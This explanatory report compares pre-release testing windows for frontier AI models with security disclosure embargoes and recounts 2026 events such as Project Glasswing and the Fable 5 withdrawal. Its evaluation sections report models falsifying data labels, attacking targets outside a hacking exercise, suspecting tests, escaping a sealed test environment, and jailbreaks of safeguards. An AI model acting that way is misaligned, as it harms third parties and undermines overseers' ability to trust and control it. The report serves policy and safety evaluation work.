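# Pre-release testing of frontier AI models when several developers are level: lessons from security disclosure embargoes

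## What is a testing window for an AI model, and how does it resemble a security embargo?

A testing window is the period before an AI model's wider release when selected outsiders can test it. Some developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, allow this testing. Only a few companies build such models. The testers include government bodies, chiefly the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). They also include private evaluators such as the research group METR. Anthropic cited METR's tests in support of its risk assessment of its Claude Fable 5.1 model.

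Computer security has a similar but much older practice. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, and both keep it secret until a set date so that a fix is ready when attackers learn of the flaw. This agreement is called an embargo. The broader practice of telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public is called coordinated disclosure. The long history of embargoes shows what can go wrong when some people are told early: people leak the information, others find the same flaw independently, those left out object, and governments ask to be told first. AI developers now face versions of all these problems. The most pressing is that another developer may reach the same capabilities independently, because several developers are close to level and some publish their models for anyone to download.

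### From training to public release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes how the model was developed. In pretraining, the model learned from web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Post-training then made it an assistant meant to follow a written statement of values. Engineers saved snapshots along the way and kept a "helpful only" version without the safeguards that stop a model from assisting with dangerous requests.

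Early signs in training suggested that the model would be far stronger than the last one. Anthropic worried that it might damage the company's own systems, so it held a 24-hour review before letting staff use the model widely. Staff got an early version on 24 February 2026. Outside groups, including government organisations, tested the model for risks from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, from manipulation and from loss of human control. On 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic announced that it would not offer the model to the public. The model had found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help in the company's own tests. Anthropic gave it to a small number of organisations that maintain important software, on terms that limit its use to cybersecurity.

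A developer makes a staged release when it gives a model to successive groups, such as government testers, then selected partners, then the public. The selected organisations, called trusted partners, usually get the model early so that they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. The testing window opens when the first outsider can test the model and closes when the model goes to a wider group, so its length depends on which wider group is meant. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported in June that OpenAI had opened GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers approved by the US administration, and that broader availability would follow within weeks. An approved customer would date the end of the window to June, and everyone else to the later general release. The same ambiguity affects the US government's review period of up to 30 days.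 That period runs before the partner stage, so the public's wait can be longer than 30 days, as the law firm Fenwick's briefing *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out.

The last stage is also less distinct than it was. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two forms of one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields must apply for Mythos. The public gets the model without all of its capabilities, and the restricted stage can continue indefinitely.

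This assumes that the developer controls the computers on which the model runs and can refuse a customer or switch the model off. But anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model's trained parameters (the numbers that training produces, also called weights), and nobody can recall them. Testing such a model can change what people receive only if it happens before publication.

### How an embargo runs

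Suppose a researcher finds that a malformed image file lets an attacker take over a phone. The researcher sends a private report, with steps to reproduce the fault, to the vendor (the company or project that maintains the code). If the vendor does not answer, the researcher can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the centre's staff try to verify the report, decide whether to take it on and then approach the vendor themselves. The vendor confirms the flaw and writes a patch, and the parties agree on a date when the patch and the details will come out together. Users still have to install the patch after it is released.

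Developing a fix in private during an embargo is hard work. *Dear Open Source Developers* (Bressers, 2026) explains that a project cannot put a secret fix in its public code repository without revealing it, so it loses the help of its automated tests and community reviewers. Bressers attributes most leaks to someone forgetting a step. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, have decided that the effort is not worth it for low- and medium-severity flaws, and now want those reported publicly.

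The length of an embargo depends on who sets the publication date. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets it at 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists. The date moves earlier if the flaw is being actively exploited, and later if fixing it requires changes to a standard or to the core of an operating system. CERT/CC argues against a shorter deadline because large organisations already find 45 days tough, and against having no deadline because researchers would then feel driven to publish on their own to force vendors to act.

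Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw, but on 13 November 2026 it changed when it publishes the details. Under its earlier *90+30 policy*, if a vendor released a patch within 90 days, Project Zero waited 30 days after the patch to publish, so a flaw fixed on day 47 became public on day 77 and one fixed on day 83 became public on day 113. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) replaced this with publication on day 90, whether or not the flaw is fixed. The limit falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. For now, a flaw fixed on day 47 stays secret 13 days longer than under the old policy, unless the vendor asks for earlier publication.

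A much shorter limit applies on linux-distros, a private mailing list that gives organisations that package Linux early notice of flaws. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets a maximum of 14 days, with fewer than seven preferred. This limit is not directly comparable with 45 or 90 days, because anyone reporting a flaw in the kernel, the core of Linux, must first go to the kernel's own security team and wait for a fix. For those flaws, the 14 days cover only the time distributors spend preparing their updates. The kernel team counts from the moment a fix exists, while linux-distros counts from the first message to the list, according to a kernel documentation patch archived on Patchew.

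### Three purposes of a testing window

The main purpose of an embargo is to have the fix ready before the attack, while a testing window can have three purposes, which require different people and different lengths of time.

One purpose of a testing window is to measure what this model can do at full strength and how well its safeguards restrain it. To measure full capability, developers often give testers versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Britain's AISI also tests models, and American developers can again give it theirs before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI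 models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph. CAISI also assesses models after release, so checking does not strictly require a window. But a window lets the developer respond to a bad result before the model is released, by delaying it, strengthening a safeguard or limiting who can use it.

Another purpose of a testing window is to give defenders a head start. Trusted partners use the model to find and fix flaws in their own code before others have a tool as good. When a flaw is in someone else's software, the partner has to report it, and an ordinary embargo begins. A testing window therefore resembles an embargo and can also start many of them. Defenders benefit only to the extent that the embargoed flaws are fixed in time.

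A window can also keep a capability from attackers for a time. Anthropic gave this reason alongside the defensive one for Mythos Preview, saying that the skills that help a defender find flaws could speed up attacks if everyone had them. The two aims conflict, because each additional partner can repair more systems but is also one more place from which access can leak. Checking the model is less demanding than either aim, because a few evaluators can do it in the time the tests take.

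### What corresponds to what

| Security embargo | Testing window |
|---|---|
| A flaw in a program | A dangerous capability of a model, such as exploiting flaws unaided |
| The finder | The developer |
| The vendor and others who hear early | Government testers, outside evaluators and trusted partners |
| The patch | A safeguard on the model, or a hardened system elsewhere |
| The publication date | The wider release |
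| A stranger finds the same flaw | Another developer reaches the same capability |

The comparison in the finder's row is loose. In an embargo, the finder and the vendor are usually separate parties, and the vendor keeps working on a fix because the finder threatens to publish. An AI developer fills both roles. It discovers the capability, writes the safeguard and, where no government steps in, picks the release date. No outsider is ready to publish the model if the safeguard is late. Customers and rivals press the developer to release sooner, whether or not the safeguard has improved.

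The patch has two counterparts in AI testing. One is a safeguard, which limits misuse of only the model that has it. The other is a hardened system, such as a browser whose developers have fixed forty flaws. The browser resists attacks that rely on those flaws, whether the attacker uses that model, a different one or no model at all.

### Where the comparison fails

A patch removes a flaw from each machine on which it is installed, and secrecy has then served its purpose for that machine. Installation takes time, and Silvanovich now assumes that attackers can work out an exploit from a published patch almost at once. Nothing comparable removes an AI capability from the world. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. O'Brien reported that Anthropic did this in June 2026, when it took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline under a government directive days after unveiling them.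 But other developers go on training their models, so partners can repair every flaw that today's model finds and still face a later model that finds more. Unlike an embargo, which can fully achieve its purpose, a testing window only provides time that someone has to use.

A frontier model is also harder for outsiders to obtain than a security flaw. Anyone can learn of a flaw from an email, and a stranger with enough skill or luck can find it independently. A frontier model is expensive to build, and a rival needs chips, data and expert staff to produce an equal. This should favour testing windows, because few organisations could reach the same point independently, and most of them are known by name.

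AI has made flaws easier to find, and security people disagree about what this means for embargoes. In a mailing-list thread archived by Openwall (2026), one view was that any flaw found with a language model is trivial for others to find, so an embargo on it is pointless. Someone replied by asking whether the finder had run a small open model on a Mac Mini or whether Anthropic had spent tens of thousands of dollars on computing. The objection is a good one and also applies to testing windows for AI models. The difficulty of discovering a secret independently is what protects it, and that difficulty can fall quickly.

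Leaks also differ, because knowing about a flaw is close to being able to exploit it. Openwall therefore forbids members of linux-distros even to hint at what they have learned, and bars them from shipping undocumented fixes to their customers. A model can leak to different degrees. If only news of it gets out, rivals and governments learn what is possible, but an attacker has nothing to run. If access gets out, for instance through a partner's stolen password, the attacker can use the model until the developer notices and closes the account. If the weights get out, the developer permanently loses control. Anthropic published more than 240 pages on Mythos Preview while withholding the model, whereas describing an embargoed flaw at that length would end the embargo.

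### Why the number of developers matters

When there is more than one developer, how long attackers wait also depends on when rivals release their models. Suppose a developer holds a model back for 30 days, but a rival matches it on day 10 and releases immediately, without safeguards that would stop an attacker. Attackers then wait 10 days. If the rival runs its own 15-day testing window, they wait 25 days. If an equal model was already public, they do not wait at all.

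Suppose a developer is the first to reach a capability and holds its model back for a window *W*, counted from that day. A rival matches the capability after a lag *L*, then holds its own model back for a time *V*. The capability stays out of attackers' hands for *W* or *L* + *V*, whichever is shorter. With several rivals, the smallest *L* + *V* applies, so another developer at the frontier can shorten the protection but never lengthen it. At parity, when two or more developers have models of comparable capability in the area under test, *L* is close to zero and the protection depends almost entirely on whether the others wait too.

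People who run embargoes already face a version of this problem, which they call rediscovery, or parallel discovery when the finders work independently at about the same time. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's limit from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027, on the ground that other models will increasingly find the same flaws that one model can. The Linux kernel's maintainers have gone further and now handle fixes for AI-found flaws in public, because several researchers tend to report the same flaw, often on the same day (Pogorelec, 2026, *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*). Silvanovich is more cautious and shortens the embargo but keeps it, judging that delay still brings some benefit in the short term.

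Testing windows should not necessarily shrink in the same way. A rival's release does not make the test results for this model less accurate, though it may make the developer less willing to wait for them. It affects the defenders' head start more directly, but a partner that has repaired its systems by day 10 keeps those repairs even if a rival releases its model on day 11. How useful a window remains among evenly matched competitors therefore depends on how long leads last, whether rivals also delay their releases, and how much testers and defenders get done during the window.

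## Who may test frontier models before release, for how long and on what terms?

Outside testers can examine a model before release only if its developer gives them access, and no general federal law in the United States requires developers to give it. Most early access therefore depends on voluntary agreements, and the time allowed varies widely. In 2026, one outside group got three days with a new model, while an executive order provided for government access of up to 30 days.

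### The agreements with CAISI

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, which resulted from a 2023 executive order by President Biden. Each company agreed to give the institute access to its major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not include every frontier developer.

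The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI, and testing continued. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST, the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, said the older agreements had by then changed to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* described the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships as ongoing, so five developers have agreements.

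Developers often give CAISI models with weaker safeguards or none. This helps testers because, when a model refuses to write an exploit, they cannot tell whether it could have written one. CAISI can also test in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can join an evaluation or comment through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce. The developer decides what to do about the results, since NIST refers only to "voluntary product improvements".

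NIST did not break down CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations by developer, by length, or by whether they took place before or after release. The total is good evidence that CAISI has experience, but it doesn't show how long its staff usually get to test a model.

### What Executive Order 14409 offers the government

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It opened a second route to early access, led by the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) rather than CAISI. These agencies must consult NIST, among other bodies, but CAISI is not named.

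The agencies first build a classified set of tests for advanced hacking ability, and the NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can then ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can let the government examine it for up to 30 days before passing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

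The order's review period lasts at most 30 days and ends when partners get the model. A developer therefore complies if it gives the government a model on 1 September, opens it to partners on 1 October and releases it to everyone on 1 December. It also complies if it gives the government only three days, because the order sets no minimum. A maximum suits security disclosure embargoes, where the danger is that a vendor stalls, but an evaluator usually needs a minimum. Nothing in the order prevents a developer that fears a rival's launch from offering a very short review.

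The order is also narrow because its threshold concerns only hacking. It would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. The Congressional Research Service sees this focus as part of a wider shift in federal policy away from AI safety, in the sense of making models behave as people intend, and towards protection against threats such as cyberattacks.

Developers who take part get promises of confidentiality, but they could not sue to enforce them under the order alone, because it includes a standard clause that it creates no right enforceable against the United States. This matters because collecting sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target, as the Congressional Research Service warns.

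Trump's order should also help with the flaws that early users find. It directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse, with voluntary help from AI companies and infrastructure operators, to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and get patches distributed. This is roughly CERT/CC's job in an ordinary embargo, but on a larger scale and with the government's priorities.

### How 90 days became 30

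The length of the review was negotiated. According to the lobbying firm BGR, a draft that Trump was due to sign on 21 May allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. Trump rejected the draft hours before the ceremony, reportedly after David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, raised concerns. The signed version allowed 30 days. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR, called the change "a minor win for the tech industry" and thought the rest of the order was substantially the same.

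Having a 30-day review instead of a 90-day one was probably more than a minor win. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to approved customers in late June and released its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, about ten weeks later, on 3 September. A 90-day review of the first model would still have been running when the second came out. A 30-day review fits between the two releases, although any partner stage has to fit there too.

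### Is a voluntary review really a licence?

Section 3(c) of the order bars the use of the testing provisions to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed one without authority from an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress, and that the courts would have blocked a permit scheme that lacked it.

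The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) nevertheless describes the result as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". As evidence, it notes that within weeks of the signing, the government had Anthropic's Fable withdrawn, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went to only a small set of companies.

Both claims can be true, because section 3(c) limits only what officials may do under section 3, not their other powers. The Congressional Research Service lists the order to suspend access to Anthropic's model among the administration's "other approaches", separate from the voluntary review. A developer deciding whether to volunteer a model will consider all of those powers, and after June it had reason to doubt that it could decline without consequences.

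### The framework that the White House did not publish

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the detailed framework. The law firm WilmerHale had expected the definition of a covered model to be a focus of rulemaking and consultation (*New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The consultation was private. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and an official said on 3 August that the work was complete.

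The next day, White House staff went through the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that Nvidia staff also took part and that uninvited companies were left guessing about the framework. The government classifies the benchmarks and thresholds, but The Next Web points out that the framework itself is not classified, so keeping it private was a choice.

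Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters for Axios' *Scoop*. By their account, it covers only closed models, whose weights the developer does not publish, that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. It is narrower than the order in one respect, because the order did not distinguish between open and closed models. It may be broader in another, since national security risks can include much more than hacking.

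The exclusion of open models also keeps out the best-known Chinese ones. Their developers would have had little reason to volunteer, an industry adviser told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Many American companies with less advanced systems will probably be left out too. There is no public test for which models count, so a developer near the boundary has to ask the government.

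While the government reviews a model, the framework limits employees' access to it, requires storage in a high-security environment and calls for detailed logs of who has used it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, which adds expertise but also means more people whose access must be controlled. Storage rules cannot remove every danger, because a model can take harmful actions during testing. During outside testing of Claude Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sealed test environment and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity.

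Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This makes the results more relevant, since further training can change both what a model can do and what it refuses to do. But a late test leaves less time to fix what testers find. If they find a serious problem in the final week, the developer can still add a filter or limit who gets access, but retraining the model would delay the release. An earlier test, followed by a short check of the final version, would avoid much of this problem, though it would take more of everyone's time.

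In September a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. CBS News found that it was still unpublished on 10 September. More than a month later, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether participating developers may also share their models with foreign governments.

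### Britain's AISI and the private evaluators

AISI, a government body, appears in developers' published results beside private groups that do similar work. Among the private groups, METR studies whether models can carry out AI research by themselves, Apollo Research looks for deception and sabotage, Irregular tests hacking, and SecureBio tests biology. Other companies try to break the models' safeguards.

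Outside testers normally work at the developer's invitation, and the developer summarizes their work in its system card, the document that accompanies a new model. They do a small part of the testing. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself, but it also gave outside testers versions with and without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and it used their findings in its launch decision.

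The table covers outside tests of two models released in September 2026. The METR row comes from Anthropic's system card and the others from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Several testers worked through an API, an interface that lets outside software send requests to a model running on the developer's computers. "Visible reasoning" means the testers could read the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

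| Tester | Model | Time | Access | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 10 business days | API with visible reasoning, plus company data and a staff interview | Automating AI research |
| Apollo Research | GPT-6 Astra | 3 days | Near-final version; fast access with visible reasoning on 2 of the days | Deception and sabotage |
| UK AISI | GPT-6 Astra | "Limited" | Model with visible reasoning | Out-of-scope attacks, sabotage, ease of monitoring |
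| SecureBio | GPT-6 Astra | – | Versions with and without safeguards | Biology |
| Irregular | GPT-6 Astra | – | Sealed environments without public internet | Hacking |
| Four private red-teaming organisations | GPT-6 Astra | – | Testing API that showed which safeguard had blocked a request | Defeating the safeguards |

Ten business days is two calendar weeks, which is how long some companies had wanted the government's review to last. METR had also tested the earlier Mythos 5, and Anthropic reported that those findings, too, agreed with its own. CAISI is harder to place in this table because the 2024 agreements did not require anyone to disclose its tests publicly.

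### What testers can find out in a few days

Testers can measure many abilities in a short window. When a computer can mark the answers, they can run hundreds of tasks at once and use more computing power to make up for having fewer days. Irregular gave Astra 226 tasks that involved finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, and Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI estimated that, without writing out any reasoning, Sol could solve mathematics problems that take a person 3.6 minutes, while Astra could solve problems that take 30.9 minutes. This is a useful warning because people who monitor a model by reading its reasoning can't see steps it doesn't write down.

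Rare behaviour takes many more runs to detect. Apollo put Astra in a simulated research job, where it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%). A tester with time for only 100 runs would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. When Apollo's instructions explained the harm that false labels would do, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs, which puts the rate under those conditions below roughly 0.015% with 95% confidence. Apollo collected this much data within three days because OpenAI let it send requests very quickly. When testing for rare behaviour, how fast a tester can send requests can matter more than how many days it has.

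Such numbers are harder to interpret, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use. In 41% of Apollo's samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it might be under test. Apollo concluded that, with so much suspicion and so little time, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. It compared Astra's suspicion with that of the older GPT-5.5 rather than GPT-5.6 Sol, whose reasoning it had not been able to read.

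AISI had the same difficulty with a worse result. It gave Astra hard hacking exercises in a simulated network where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to insert malicious code into someone else's software project. When the instructions prohibited internet access more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500 runs. A developer can use that finding before release by changing the model's instructions or warning customers. But Astra often reasoned that the network might be simulated, and AISI did not know whether it would attack real targets. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published.

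Some tasks take a long time to run. OpenAI's own experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser without human guidance. It succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the test version lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to defeat the official release. Those 41 hours are more than half of a three-day window. Testers can run several attempts at once, but they cannot start the second stage until they have examined the first. AISI completed four tests of how well people could monitor Astra, all using simple questions and answers, but ran out of time to finish those in which the model carries out long tasks by itself. It measured abilities that could help Astra evade a monitor but did not directly test whether Astra would succeed.

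Studies with people are slower still. To judge whether Astra could help a novice make a known biological weapon, OpenAI relied mainly on written questions about laboratory work. Astra passed the warning level on three of the four question sets, two of which may have become too easy to be informative. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as dangerous in this area, and noted that studies of people working in real laboratories might later change its conclusion. A month would not be enough to recruit and train participants for such a study, run the experiments and analyse the results.

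More days would also do little to reduce testers' dependence on the developer. METR based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on its knowledge of earlier models and on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It supplemented these with its own experiments. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, and it called the assessment preliminary. It did not set out to check whether Anthropic had followed its own policies. This arrangement let METR learn much more in ten days than experiments alone would have, but an outside tester working this way has to trust most of what the developer provides.

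The search for ways around safeguards shows a similar imbalance. One part of OpenAI's automated search used about 200,000 GPU hours, and OpenAI's staff could see both the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. The staff found new ways to make Astra help with exploits and added defences against them. The four outside organisations found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. That result is mildly reassuring, but they had less information than OpenAI's staff, and attackers will have far longer to search.

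On this evidence, a window of two weeks to a month is well suited to measuring abilities and testing whether obvious attacks work. It also gives evaluators time to follow up a surprising result, which three days often does not. It is much too short to establish that a model is safe, and the testers did not claim to have done that.

### What the law requires

Legal duties on outside testing are weaker than the amount of testing might suggest. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, but companies can do this themselves. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, calls for independent outside evaluators. It allows exceptions, such as when a model is no riskier than one already assessed or when a company has looked for a qualified evaluator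 and found none.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires a large developer to publish its approach to catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also report how far outside evaluators were involved, though it does not have to hire any. Anthropic includes outside testing in the single framework it uses to comply with the California law and the EU code, so even light requirements can support regular outside testing once a company has built it into its procedures.

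New York has also legislated on frontier models, according to the law firm Pillsbury, and a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws. The Congressional Research Service cites a House bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, that would require certain models to be evaluated before release. Until Congress passes such a requirement, the US government's 30 days depend on the developer's consent.

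## What happened to the first releases held back for testing or defence in 2026?

Between April and July 2026, Anthropic chose to limit Claude Mythos Preview to selected users, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In the same period, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models it had just released, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Such delays can allow time to measure a model and its safeguards, give defenders a head start, or keep a capability from attackers.

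| Model | Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Staff use before the announcement | 24 February – 7 April | 42 |
| Mythos Preview | Partners only, until the public got Fable 5 | 7 April – 9 June | 63 |
| Fable 5 | First public release | 9 – 12 June | 3 |
| Fable 5 | Off the market | 12 June – 1 July | 19 |
| Mythos 5 | Unavailable to all partners | 12 – 26 June | 14 |
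| GPT-5.6 | Private red-teaming before the preview | 3 – 26 June | 23 |
| GPT-5.6 | Preview for selected companies | 26 June – 9 July | 13 |

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because it lacked safeguards that reliably blocked the model's most dangerous outputs. It also expected other developers to build models with similar skills, and in June it estimated that many would do so within 6 to 12 months. Through Project Glasswing, it tried to get important software repaired before those models arrived.

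Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on 7 April, named 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got the model, and many partners had already been using it for several weeks. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. By then the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It had also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Maintainers had fixed both flaws before the announcement.

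Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May, 45 days after the announcement, reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Britain's AISI also tested the model's ability to carry out attacks, and reported that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks.

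Mozilla could fix Firefox's flaws quickly because the code was its own. Anthropic gave no total for how many of the 10,000 flaws its partners had fixed, so Firefox may be an unusually good case. Anthropic did publish figures for open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, and repairs were slow there. It had scanned more than 1,000 projects with the model, which flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202 and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were high or critical. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75.

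Some of the gap arose because many reports were recent and because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without a public notice. Maintainers were also short of time. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. The model had made flaws easy to find, but checking them, reporting them and designing fixes still took skilled people.

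The backlog then grew. In May, Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026) told a security mailing list that 1,596 flaws of all severities had been reported and 97 fixed. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 reported and 629 fixed, including flaws found by its other models. That is 532 more fixes in 164 days, or about three a day. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to fix the other 4,458, although some of those reports are mistaken or describe flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the number reported fell between October and November because many of the reports sent to maintainers turned out to duplicate earlier ones from Anthropic.

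Outsiders have questioned these figures. The security writer Bruce Schneier thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected to having to take the company's word for it (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic says that publishing details before a fix is available would endanger users. Instead, it publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, so that anyone can later check the details against it. But a fingerprint cannot show whether an undisclosed flaw is real or serious.

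About five months into the project, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found only 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while the company's summary gave 421. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity grades and the maintainers put 51.3%. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells vulnerability data and has a commercial interest in the subject. But Anthropic's own reviewers had found in May that the model often overrated flaws, so the headline count of 10,000 serious flaws may be too high.

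The delay gave partners a head start on securing their own code. It also kept the model from general release for 63 days, despite a case of unauthorised access. The delay was much too short for open-source software. By day 45, maintainers had fixed about one in seven of the serious flaws reported to them, and Anthropic had not reported most of the serious flaws it believed the model had found. A longer delay would have helped only if more people had been available to check and repair the code.

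Anthropic seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. On 2 June it invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many in sectors such as power, water and health care, and planned to shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The new organisations had at most a week with the model before the public got Fable 5, though Fable's safeguards preserved much of their advantage. In October Anthropic began moving Glasswing members into a broader programme with three levels of access, so restricted access has continued well beyond the original launch.

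### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In the 2 June announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed the safeguards needed to release a model as capable as Mythos, and that making them both strong and precise was a major challenge. It was able to release Fable 5 a week later largely because it gave up precision. Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor each exchange and block requests that could help an attacker. Anthropic set Fable's classifiers to also block many requests that were probably harmless, which left a wide safety margin.

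The US government, AISI, private groups and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards before launch. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of dangerous tasks. Anthropic warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks would probably be found.

On 12 June, three days after the release, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government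 over the loss of access.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had used prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards and led it to identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, that the government's letter gave no specifics, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. In an embargo, by contrast, customers keep using the product while the vendor writes a fix.

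Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it also tried the same tasks on other models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model tested, including Anthropic's own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, attackers could get from other models whatever they lost when Fable 5 was withdrawn.

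Over the next two weeks Anthropic worked with officials and Amazon on a new classifier. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts ordinary coding work more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". On 26 June the government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Other partners, including those abroad, had to wait longer. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

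Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, technical staff to help with the tests, quick reports of serious jailbreaks and computing power for government research. It presented these as a mix of existing work and new proposals, and did not call them conditions for lifting the controls.

The withdrawal led to a better defence against one technique, but Anthropic could probably have trained the new classifier while Fable 5 stayed available, since developers routinely fix jailbreaks in models already in use. Defenders were worse off because Glasswing partners went at least 14 days without Mythos 5, although the order did not affect Anthropic's other models.

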